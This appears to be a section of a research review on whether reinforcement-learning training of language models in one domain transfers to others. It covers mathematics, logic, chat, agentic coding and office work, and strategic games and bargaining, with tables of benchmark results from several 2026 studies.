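Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems each. The logic problems involved islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, and there were 36 kinds of puzzles. The table shows the gain during training in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
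|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training Qwen on logic problems improved its mathematics almost as much as training it on mathematics problems did, but mathematics training did little for its logic. The team suggests that Qwen had seen a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, so practice of any kind could help it draw on that knowledge, but it had seen few logic problems and puzzles and had to practise them directly. If that is right, how much a model improves in a subject by training on others depends mainly on what it already knows about that subject. Law and medicine are well covered in books and on the web, so training in other subjects might improve a model's performance in them more than it does on logic puzzles.

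Guessing on GPQA would score 25%, but the model started at about 10% and the copy trained on mathematics reached only 19.6%, so much of its gain probably came from learning to answer in the expected format.

### Open-ended answers and the kind of reward

Neither experiment included open-ended requests. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) included them in *Where and What to Reward?* and separated the effect of the practice questions from the effect of the reward. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, using contest mathematics, web questions (mostly in science and engineering) or open-ended chat.

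For some copies, a checker compared the final answer with a known one. For others, a reward model trained on people's preferences between responses set the reward by scoring the whole response without seeing a correct answer. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's response to one from a version of GPT-4, and AlpacaEval also corrects for response length.

| Prompts and reward | HumanEval | MATH500 | GPQA | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
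|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.5 | 71.6 | 43.4 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 82.9 | 79.8 | 43.4 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions, answer checker | 84.2 | 77.6 | 38.9 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 81.1 | 78.8 | 49.0 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.0 | 78.6 | 45.5 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 82.3 | 79.2 | 49.0 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

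Training on mathematics raised the programming score by 24.4 points and training on web questions raised it by 25.7, although neither set contained more than a few programming problems. Training on chat raised it by 23.8 and nearly matched training on mathematics on MATH500, though only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics.

The quality of open-ended responses depended much more on how the model was trained. With an answer checker, the AlpacaEval score stopped at about 30 to 35%. With a reward model, it rose further as the training prompts became more open-ended, reaching 61.2% for chat prompts. The order stayed the same when Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the responses instead. Because the reward model had learned from human preferences, these gains are closer to direct practice than to transfer.

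Training on mathematics still raised the model's AlpacaEval score from 4.3% to 29.9%, but part of that gain came from the model learning to end its responses. The share of its Arena-Hard responses that ran to the 4,096-token limit fell from a quarter before training to about 3% after.

AlpacaEval covers many kinds of requests, so it is a weak measure of writing in particular. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, compared two Qwen models from other developers on a creative-writing test. The model trained on checkable questions from many subjects scored 39.2, and the model trained on chat with a reward model scored 41.7. The gap was far wider on WildBench, a set of real users' requests, where they scored 13.3 and 44.7 respectively. Creative writing may therefore depend less on the kind of reward than conversation does,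 although the two developers' methods also differed in other ways.

### Why the studies disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from the starting model's measured accuracy. Yang, Wang and colleagues put Qwen3-4B-Base at about 40% on MATH500 before training it, whereas Yin and colleagues measured 71.6% for the same model. Yin and colleagues' prompts and scoring evidently recovered answers that the other team's missed. The copies that Yang, Wang and colleagues trained on science, logic and puzzles finished between 58% and 63%, still below Yin and colleagues' starting figure. Yin and colleagues also found no gain on GPQA from training on mathematics with an answer checker.

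Some of the gain in programming after training on mathematics may also come from better formatting. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, wrote the symbols for a line break instead of real line breaks in many of its programs. Repairing 239 of its answers raised its MBPP score from 9.8% to 43.1% without any training.

Yin and colleagues also started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions. Training it on mathematics raised its HumanEval score by only 1.8 points and its AlpacaEval score by 2.5, while training it on chat with a reward model raised AlpacaEval by 14.3. The small gains from mathematics agree with the results of Hu and colleagues, whose small model already gave readable answers and gained only a few points in any subject.

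Results can be hard to interpret even when training starts from a tuned model. When Hu and colleagues trained the same Llama model on their mathematics problems, its MedQA score rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, while its MBPP score fell from 56.1% to 39.5%. Mathematics problems can't have taught it that much medicine, but they may have led it to think before choosing an option or to state its choice more clearly.

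Practice on mathematics didn't help with LegalBench even though its questions have known answers, so checkable answers alone don't guarantee transfer. Training directly on law can help a great deal. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) reports that RL on 10,000 multiple-choice law questions raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 41.8% to 60.8% on LawBench, another law test. For writing, RL that scored each piece against a list of criteria doubled the model's WritingBench score from 33.7 to 67.4. Both gains start from a base model, so they too come partly from learning the answer format.

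### When one subject interferes with another

If transfer is weak, a company can train its model on several subjects, but the subjects may conflict. Yang, Wang and colleagues found that a model trained on science and then mathematics scored 25.4% in science and 77.8% in mathematics, while the opposite order gave 40.8% and 83.3%. When they trained on mathematics, science and logic, the average score ranged from 56.3% to 70.0% depending on the order. Mixing all three subjects together gave a slightly higher average of 71.9%.

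The conflict is sharper when one subject is graded by an answer checker and the other by a reward model. Cai and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics and chat. Its average chat score was 31.0 when chat came last, but −0.1 when mathematics came last (one of the chat tests allows negative scores). A Qwen model trained on mathematics and then chat scored 9.6 points lower on chat than one trained on chat alone. Cai and colleagues point out that mathematics training makes a model's word choice less varied and chat training makes it more varied, so a model trained on mathematics first explores less when it moves on to chat.

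A simple approximation shows how the conflict arises. A training step on subject A changes the loss on subject B, which is the quantity training tries to reduce, by about

−(step size) × (gradient for A · gradient for B).

The gradient for a subject records how its loss responds to a small change in each model parameter, and the dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. Training on A also improves B if the sum is positive and makes B worse if it is negative. Cai and colleagues found that the sum was often negative for mathematics and chat. When they removed the conflicting part of each update separately in each component of the network, the Qwen model's chat average rose from 38.0 to 50.6, with no loss in mathematics. At least some of the interference therefore comes from the training method.

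### Larger models and broader practice

People who expect training on checkable tasks to produce broad ability can reply that these models are too small and practised too few kinds of task. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) provide the best support for training on more kinds of task in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*. They collected 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables. Models with 7 and 32 billion parameters trained on this mixture beat the leading open reasoning models by 7.3% and 7.8% on 17 tests. But the tests covered the same six subjects, so the gains may come from direct practice.

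Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, trained small models on the same six subjects, with at most 1,000 problems from each. An even mixture improved every subject more than training on any single one did. Training on tables raised the simulation score by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised it by only 5.0. The gradients for mathematics and programming aligned only weakly with those of the other subjects, and sometimes pointed the opposite way. The team thinks this is because pretraining had already covered both subjects heavily. When they chose subjects partly by how well their gradients aligned with the rest, the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 31.8% to 33.9%. These results support training on a variety of subjects, but they also suggest that mathematics and programming, the two subjects companies favour most, are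 poor sources of transfer.

Training on a wider range of subjects has not yet helped open-ended work in the same way. Yin and colleagues also tested General-Reasoner-4B, which its developers had trained on 230,000 checkable questions from many subjects. On AlpacaEval, whose requests have no reference answer, it scored 30.3%, almost the same as a model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. Hu and colleagues trained a model on their own mixture of about 13,000 problems from each of their three groups. It gained 1.91 points in programming but lost 3.62 in mathematics and 2.17 on the specialist tests.

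Evidence on how model size affects transfer is limited. Researchers increasingly combine checkable and open-ended rewards, as *CARE-RL* (2026) describes, but the models they use are still small. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026), for example, covers five subjects with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, larger versions of a model did not reliably transfer better than smaller ones, but the versions often also started from different models. Three of their four largest models also improved very little or got worse in the subjects they had practised, so they had little to transfer.

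### Measuring transfer against direct practice

A raw gain in law or writing is hard to interpret without knowing how much direct practice would have achieved. Researchers could report

transfer share = gain from practice on mathematics / gain from equal practice on the target task.

If chat training with a reward model counts as direct practice, Yin and colleagues' AlpacaEval scores put the share at 45% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 43% for the 8-billion-parameter one, so doubling the size made no real difference. The share is 17% for the Llama model that already followed instructions. That figure is probably a better guide to commercial models, because companies also train their models to follow instructions.

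An experiment to settle the point would measure this share in tuned models from a few billion to several hundred billion parameters. Some copies would train on mathematics and code, others on a broad mixture of checkable subjects that excludes law, medicine and writing, and others on the target tasks. Half of the legal and medical questions would come with the relevant statute or clinical guideline. If training on mathematics helped only on those questions, reasoning would have transferred and the obstacle would have been missing facts. Lawyers, doctors and editors would judge the open-ended work without knowing which copy had produced it. If the share rose steadily with model size and variety of training, that would support the optimists. If it stayed near 17%, companies would have to keep paying for training in each profession where they wanted to use their models.

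## Whether agents trained on one kind of work plan better in another

Most of the experiments described so far score a single answer to a single question. An agent instead works on one task for many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or office software, and small weaknesses add up. Suppose a task takes 40 steps and any error makes the agent fail. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would finish 45% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish 67%. An agent could therefore do much better in an unfamiliar field by becoming slightly more careful, without planning any better.

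### Practice on 1,700 programming tasks

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) of Surge AI used RL to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. The model had to change an existing software project in 1,000 of the tasks and produce something through a terminal in the other 700. It never saw the tests that scored its work.

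The reward for an attempt was

*R* = *G* × (requested checks passed / all requested checks),

where *G* is 1 if everything that worked before still works, and 0 otherwise. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 checks earns 0.25. One that passes all 12 but breaks a single existing feature earns nothing. The terminal tasks had no existing features to protect, so their reward was simply the fraction of checks passed.

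Partial credit matters here for the same reason as in the *Manufactoria* experiment. The team sampled eight attempts per task, and if each attempt has a 5% chance of fully solving the task, there is about a 66% chance that none of them does.

After one pass through the training tasks, the team gave the model six tests that included none of them. The scores are percentages of tasks solved in one attempt.

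| Test | What it asks for | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixes to existing software | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE | New features in existing software | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hard command-line jobs | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder, longer command-line jobs | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | A revision of Terminal-Bench 3 | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
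| SWE-Marathon | Complete systems, built over several hours | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 |

The SWE-Marathon result is the most interesting and the least certain. The benchmark's tasks include cloning a whole product, and experts estimated that some would take a person up to 400 hours. Nothing in the training set was on that scale. But the model went from solving 1 of the 20 tasks to solving 5, and the team calculated that a difference that large would appear by chance about 9% of the time. The six results together are unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001). The size of the individual gains is less certain, because the "before" scores for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 came from other testers. When the team tested the untrained model on DeepSWE, it scored 26.5%, not the 31.0% the other testers had reported.

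The untrained model usually failed narrowly. Its median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests of the requested feature. Mehta and colleagues compared attempts on tasks that only the trained model solved, and found four recurring faults in the untrained one:

- It lost requirements. On a task with 20 requirements, it built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, and failed 16 of 137 tests.
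- It tested only what it had built. A feature had to work for both named and unnamed functions, and the model wrote tests only for the unnamed kind, which already worked.
- It broke things that worked. Asked to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, it deleted two components that it had instructions to keep.
- It checked its work against its own assumptions. It treated a two-dimensional physics problem as one-dimensional, then compared the result with data built on the same mistake.

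The trained model avoided these faults on the same tasks. When it had to write a decompression program without a reference version, it first wrote a compressor to check whether compressed data came back intact. The team concludes that the model learned "a way of finishing work" and little new domain knowledge. The cases fit that conclusion, but the team chose them from the successes, so the cases don't show how often training fixed each fault or whether it introduced others.

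All of this is near transfer, because the tests were still programming and command-line work. They differed from the training tasks in length, format and, in two cases, the harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). Even near transfer isn't guaranteed. According to *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), agents trained to fix reported bugs do not reliably get better at writing tests or building libraries. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), training on 10,300 recorded attempts at work in software projects raised a 27-billion-parameter model's average on Terminal-Bench 2.1 only from 47.0% to 50.0%.

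### From office work to software

Two months earlier, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, had tested transfer between less similar kinds of work. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 office tasks, none of them in software engineering. The tasks involved documents, spreadsheets, web research, calendars and planning. The model first imitated 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and then trained by RL. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use.

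The model's score on new office tasks rose from 10.0% to 27.5%. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, or about 42 more of the 731 tasks. The standard error of that difference is roughly 2.2 points, so luck on individual tasks probably doesn't explain the gain.

The team calls what improved "goal-directed execution". An agent sets a goal, acts, updates its picture of the situation and compares that picture with the goal. In a long task, these cycles are nested. The paper's example is a review of a company's software subscriptions to advise on which to renew, renegotiate or cancel. The agent must find the contracts, learn the budget and notice periods, collect usage figures, put the prices on a common basis and look into odd cases, and each of these goals contains smaller ones. Ritchie and colleagues distinguish four abilities, each of which can fail at any level.

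| Ability | A possible failure in the subscription review | A failure by the untrained model on a software task |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals | It converts every price to a monthly figure, which hides an annual contract that renews next week | It rewrote a feature from scratch although the project already had functions for it |
| Building a picture of the situation | It sees that automated accounts do most of the work in a tool, then counts only human logins, so the tool looks idle | It read the project's central checking code but did not use it, and wrote a faulty check of its own |
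| Holding on to the larger aim | It cancels a cheap tool to meet the budget and breaks another tool that relied on it | It wrote correct code, then undid it to satisfy an outdated test |
| Checking the result | It trusts the finance department's list, which omits subscriptions that staff put on individual cards | It confirmed that new functions existed but not whether other code still called the old ones |

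Some simple counts from SWE-Bench Pro are consistent with this. The trained model ran formal tests in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%. It reread less material, and its changes averaged 112 added lines instead of 416.

### Other explanations for the office result

Ritchie and colleagues present the link between long, branching tasks and these abilities as a hypothesis. They didn't vary the structure of the tasks or train a copy on an equal amount of software work for comparison. They did only one full training run, so it's unknown how much the gain would vary between runs.

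Details in a companion paper, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), suggest simpler causes for part of the gain, one of which is the reward. An attempt that met less than half of a task's criteria still earned up to 0.40 for using tools, using more than three different ones, and finishing normally. An attempt that met one criterion in ten could therefore earn four times what its result alone would have earned. This partial credit directly rewards persistence, and the team didn't run a version without it.

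The imitation stage is another possible cause. Kimi K2.6 may already have had the habit of testing its work, perhaps from its own training on code, and passed it on through the 3,000 examples. The office tasks also included work in a terminal, as SWE-Bench Pro does, so the way of working differed less between training and test than the subject matter, which was completely different.

The case studies also leave out tasks that the trained model newly failed, which makes training look more effective than it was. The team examined 77 software tasks that only the trained model solved, but that model's net gain was about 42 tasks. If both figures come from the same runs, the trained model failed about 35 tasks that the untrained one had solved. They may come from different runs, since the team also lists 12 newly solved office tasks, although the trained model's score of 27.5% means that it solved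 only 11 of the 40.

Surge AI sells training tasks, so both studies amount to evidence that its product is worth buying. It did publish results that complicate its case, including a drop in performance when it went through the same office tasks a second and third time.

### Training in one small world and testing in another

In January 2026, Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta and several universities, who had no data to sell, looked for transfer between agent environments in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model some preparatory SFT, then trained each copy by RL in one of four simulated settings and tested it in all four. The settings were household chores (ALFWorld), an online shop (WebShop), a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban) and laboratory experiments (SciWorld). The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

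| Trained on | Chores | Shop | Puzzle | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Chores | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Shop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Puzzle | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| Laboratory | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Every copy of the model improved greatly in the setting it was trained on and got worse in the other three. Training on laboratory work did the least damage, followed by the puzzle, the shop and the chores. Realism evidently didn't explain this ranking, since the abstract puzzle did less damage than the realistic housework.

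Liu and colleagues identified two properties that matched the ranking. One is how much the agent has to read at each step, measured in characters (1,572 for the chores and 3,114 for the puzzle). The other is planning complexity, measured as the average number of steps per attempt, with each failure counted as 50 steps. This average ranged from 33.9 for the shop to 44.0 for the puzzle. The pattern is only suggestive because it rests on four settings.

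They then tested the first property by adding irrelevant text to what the agent read in half of the training attempts, such as a monitor in the kitchen showing a random shopping page. The task and reward stayed the same. Success in unseen settings improved in all six comparisons. The relative gains were 7.0%, 33.4% and 5.7% for the models in the table. For models without the preparatory training, the gains calculated from the published scores were about 20%, 22% and 30%, less than the paper reports. But 14 of the 15 scores in unseen settings were still lower than before RL, so the extra text limited the loss but seldom produced a net gain. Nobody ran the equivalent test on planning complexity, which is much closer to strategic competence.

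Writing out reasoning before each action also protected the other skills. The copy trained on chores scored 30.5% in the shop with written reasoning and 1.0% when both training and testing left it out.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, found slightly better transfer across five environments with Qwen models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model gained an average of 50.7 points in the environment where it had trained and 3.3 in the others, and the larger one gained 41.5 and 3.4. Related tasks sometimes helped a lot. Training the larger model to answer questions with a search engine raised its shopping score from 28.6% to 47.1%, but training it to move around a grid lowered the score to 10.3%. A mixture of training environments gave the best overall balance, which fits the view that variety produces general skill.

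These environments are tiny next to Surge AI's tasks and the models are much weaker, so the small gains may be a poor guide to commercial systems. But the results do show that practice at acting over many steps doesn't by itself make a model better at acting elsewhere.

### From code to other work

Companies train agents most heavily on software, so transfer from code to other work matters most. There is only a little independent evidence about it. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared several agents built from the same model, Qwen3-32B. Two of them, SA-SWE-32B (described in *SkyRL-Agent*, 2025) and DeepSWE (unrelated to the test of that name), were trained by RL on about 4,500 software tasks. The project's own agent was trained to imitate 100,000 recorded attempts at software repairs, computer-support questions and questions about a cryptocurrency.

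| Test | Qwen3-32B | SA-SWE-32B | DeepSWE | OpenThoughts agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 29.1 | 39.4 | 42.2 | 54.0 |
| Calling software functions | 68.3 | 74.8 | 77.2 | 85.9 |
| Healthcare tasks | 6.8 | 15.8 | 8.7 | 47.8 |
| General assistant tasks | 9.7 | 11.5 | 16.5 | 23.6 |
| Finance tasks | 9.3 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 44.0 |

The two RL agents improved on all four tests outside programming, by about 5 points on average, compared with 10 and 13 points on software repairs. These gains show far transfer in subject matter, though it is modest. Transfer was also uneven, since SA-SWE-32B fell from 28.9% to 17.3% on Aider Polyglot, another programming test.

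The OpenThoughts agent's gains in healthcare and finance are much larger, and its developers did not use those tests when designing it. Some of the improvement is probably the agent equivalent of format gain, since learning to run commands, read the output and stop at the right moment would raise every score in the table. A model that can't operate its harness fails a medical task regardless of its medical knowledge, and Raoof and colleagues note that a smaller relative of the starting model did poorly in their usual harness. They scored each model in two harnesses and kept the better result, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

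Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, report that people already use coding agents to prepare taxes and organise notes, and point out that office work takes place in software. An agent that has learned to handle files and programs has therefore learned part of almost every desk job. Tool habits can also carry over on a smaller scale. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on mathematics with a code tool also improved on physics, biology, business and philosophy questions, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025).

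### How much of this is strategy

Strategic competence includes keeping a goal in mind and checking progress toward it. A manager who forgets why a project exists, or never finds out whether it is working, is likely to fail even with a clever plan. If coding practice strengthens these habits in other kinds of work, it builds part of what long-term strategy requires.

The subscription review doesn't test strategic reasoning about another party, because the agent's job ends when it recommends renegotiating a contract. In the negotiation itself, the vendor knows its lowest price and won't reveal it. It may offer a discount that expires on Friday, or guess that the customer can't easily switch. The agent would have to work out what the vendor wants and believes, while the vendor did the same with the agent. The closest test in the Surge AI results is a customer-service test with simulated customers,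 on which the office-trained model's score rose from 54.8% to 60.1%. A customer with a request is much easier to deal with than a rival, so tests in games and bargaining are better suited to measuring strategic reasoning.

Checking is also harder outside software, since a negotiator, for example, has no formal test to run. In the office and software tasks, agents don't have to decide what is worth pursuing, because the instructions state the goal, and they rarely have to manage limited money.

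### Measuring the missing direction

In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon trained one model through eight successive stages, including separate ones for general agent work, coding agents and search. They scored each stage mainly on the tests it was meant to improve, so their results don't show how the coding-agent stage affected customer service or office work. The finished model did slightly better on both general-agent tests they tracked than it had before the coding-agent stage (45.3% against 42.8%, and 85.3% against 83.8%), but two other stages came in between. Running every test on every intermediate version would separate these effects without any new training.

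A controlled experiment would need four copies of one model, each trained with equal computing power. The first would practise long software tasks. The second would practise the same tasks cut into short pieces, each scored separately. The third would earn rewards only for operating its tools correctly and finishing, whether or not the work was right. The fourth would practise office work. Researchers would then test all four on office work in a harness none of them had used, and repeat the experiment over several training runs.

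If the first copy did no better than the third, only skill with tools would have transferred. If it did better than the second, the model would have learned something from long tasks that it doesn't learn from short ones, which is the hypothesis that Ritchie and colleagues left open. Comparing it with the fourth copy would show how much of the benefit of direct practice a model can get from software tasks. Half of the test tasks should also change partway through, with a supplier raising its price or a colleague withdrawing. If the advantage held up on those tasks, that would be evidence of better planning. If it disappeared, practice on code would have made the model more thorough but not a better planner.

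## Whether reasoning skill becomes skill in games, bargaining and running a business

The last step from narrow training to strategic competence is the only one that needs an opponent. An agent that can plan a long programming job may still lose to someone who hides information, bluffs or changes the terms halfway through. Researchers test strategic skill mainly by having models play one another and, more recently, by giving them businesses to run. Almost all the models they test are finished products, so the results are better evidence of how much strategic skill a model has than of where it came from.

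### A war game with and without a clock

Some companies release a model in two versions, an ordinary one that answers quickly and a reasoning one that writes out long working first. The two usually share their pretraining, so comparing them gives a rough idea of what the reasoning adds. *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares such pairs in a two-player war game. Each side commands an identical set of units and sees only part of the enemy's forces. The map is made of hexagons, and its forests and hills slow movement and strengthen defence. The game has one mode that gives the models unlimited time for each turn and another that carries on while they think.

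Li and colleagues rated the models from their results, much as chess federations rate players. If one player's rating is *D* points above another's, its expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%. They also gave larger rating gains for quick wins in which many units survived.

| Model | Unlimited time, reasoning / ordinary | Real time, reasoning / ordinary |
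|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1206 / 835 | 843 / 915 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1006 / 877 | 972 / 1157 |

With unlimited time, the reasoning version of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 371 points ahead of the ordinary version and won all its matches. Without the bonus for decisive wins, the lead was still 269 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 82%. With a time limit, the reasoning version was 73 points behind.

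That reversal comes mostly from differences in speed. In a separate comparison, the ordinary Qwen model acted 492 times per game and the reasoning one 95 times. GLM-4.6, which came first in real time, ran on unusually fast servers. Faster hardware would shrink the reasoning models' disadvantage, and few business negotiations require an answer within seconds.

The lead with unlimited time is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues attribute it to explicit deliberation and planning, but Moonshot hasn't disclosed every task it used to turn one version into the other. The lead is strong evidence of transfer if the extra training was all mathematics and code, but if that training included games or long tasks with tools, some of the lead comes from more direct practice.

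Qwen3-8B allows a cleaner comparison, because users can switch its written reasoning on or off without changing its parameters. It scored 925 with reasoning and 791 without. Both scores come from the same trained model, so at least in this case the gain came from reasoning longer on each move. The model must have learned to use the extra reasoning well at some stage, but the comparison can't show which part of its training was responsible.

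### Opponents who reveal their plans

A war game with fixed rules may resemble something a model has already seen. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a program that invents card games with betting. In one game, each player holds three cards from an eight-card deck. The players bet, may risk a chip to peek at an opposing card, draw again, and sometimes choose Press, Hold or Bluff simultaneously. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 such games.

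The team also asked three models to write complete strategies as programs and set other models to play against them. In half of this experiment, the rulebook included the program's strategy. For five of the games, the team could calculate the best and worst possible replies to each program, and scored each player by

efficiency = (player's result − worst reply's result) / (best reply's result − worst reply's result).

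| Model | Opponent's strategy disclosed | Opponent's strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores just above 1 reflect sampling error. When the rulebook includes the strategy, the game is much like a mathematics contest problem, which states everything the solver needs. The two stronger models' near-perfect scores are consistent with practice on such problems carrying over. Running a business differs from this game because suppliers and rival firms don't disclose their plans.

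The lower scores against hidden strategies don't necessarily show poor play. Each match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier ones, so they had almost no evidence of their opponent's habits. Suppose a program always folds when it faces a large bet. A player who knows this should bet large on every hand, but a player who doesn't would risk heavy losses by doing so, because the program might call. Without knowing the opponent's strategy, even a perfect player would usually score below 1.

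Comparing the models with perfect play is more informative. For 27 of the games, Shadarevian and colleagues calculated an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing theirs alone. Against an equilibrium player, the five leading models broke even, while the three weakest lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra chose one of the best available moves in 99.1% of its decisions.

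Equilibrium play also requires randomness, so that an opponent can't predict when a player is bluffing. The models seldom varied their choices, and the strongest gave the same answer almost every time. The team estimated that this predictability lost them only about 0.06 chips in a single deal, but an opponent who played the same model for months would have far more opportunity to exploit it.

A language model also scored the reasoning behind 9,778 moves. Planning further ahead was associated with better results in the games that depend most on later play, as was reasoning about hidden cards in the games where those cards matter most. Reasoning about the opponent was not associated with better results, though it might have helped if the same two players had met repeatedly.

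### Planning in games that nobody drills

arielb1, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suspects that models have improved mainly at planning in fields where laboratories drill them, and at keeping track of long instructions. On a short task in a field that the laboratories neglect, arielb1 expects the newest models to be not much better than GPT-4.

The invented card games are a reasonable test of this because they are short and new. The tournament didn't include GPT-4, but its weakest entrant, Llama 3.3 70B from late 2024, finished 3.3 chips per game behind GPT-6 Astra. Each player in the example above starts with only ten chips. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.8 chips in the one-third of games where the best move depends least on what happens later, and 5.0 chips in the one-third where it depends most, so newer models are better at planning in these games.

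The poker-like games may still have been familiar to some models, because training on poker would prepare a model for the whole genre, even though none had seen these particular games. The team therefore built six other games, including a board game, a market and a contract negotiation. In each, ten models finished in much the same order as in the betting games, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.88. The link remained after the team controlled for the models' standing on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, though with only ten models that result is imprecise (0.90, with an interval from 0.34 to 1.00). It suggests that strategic games draw on something in common beyond whatever makes a chatbot popular.

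### Planning and bargaining in the same models

The largest comparison, *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), rated 39 models on ten very different games. It based the ratings on 147,015 matches and used a leaderboard run by Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle. Gemini 4 Carbon led in November 2026 with a rating of 424, followed by Gemini 4 Argon (361) and Claude Fable 5.2 (356).

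The team examined two models in detail because their overall ratings were almost equal in the first release, 247 for Claude Opus 5 and 243 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By November the ratings were 248 and 222. These are the results of their matches against each other:

| Game | Opus 5 won | Drawn | Sol won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Four in a Row | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Dots and Boxes | 28 | 0 | 8 |
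| Lines of Action (a board game) | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| Dark Hex (a board game with hidden moves) | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Coin Game (played in teams) | 7 | 26 | 7 |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Poker | 82 | 0 | 118 |
| Bargaining | 2 | 12 | 8 |

Plomecka and colleagues conclude that Opus 5 is stronger at planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, and Sol at handling uncertainty, other minds and language. They asked 15 game researchers and enthusiasts to rate how much each of ten games requires each skill, then weighted the models' results by those ratings. Chess got the highest rating for planning, 4.93 out of 5, yet Sol won all eight chess games, so planning as measured here evidently isn't a single skill that a model either has or lacks.

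Effort accounts for some of the difference. Opus 5 wrote 1.7 to 2.9 times as much reasoning per turn as Sol in the four board games it dominated, and Sol wrote more than twice as much as Opus 5 in poker and bargaining. They also played poker in different styles. Opus 5 bet or raised in about half of its actions, while Sol did so in 29% and checked or called more often.

Two models are too few to show whether these abilities generally rise together, so the table below uses the published ratings for all 39 models. It gives the correlation between the models' rankings in pairs of games, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The poker figures cover only the 28 models that played poker.

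| | Chess | Lines of Action | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of Action | 0.63 | | |
| Bargaining | 0.62 | 0.68 | |
| Poker | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

Models' skill at bargaining correlates more closely with their skill at chess or Lines of Action than with their skill at poker. If planning on a board and dealing with other people were separate abilities, bargaining should correlate more closely with poker. Among models ranging from small, cheap ones to the largest, those that are good at one of these games tend to be good at the others.

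This broad pattern could still hide differences between successive releases. The ratings for successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus are more revealing, because the company improved the model each time but may not have improved every skill.

| Model | Four in a Row | Lines of Action | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 | 380 | 172 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 190 | 0 | 188 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 428 | 405 | 172 |
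| Claude Opus 5 | 678 | 822 | 152 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 533 | 608 | 234 |

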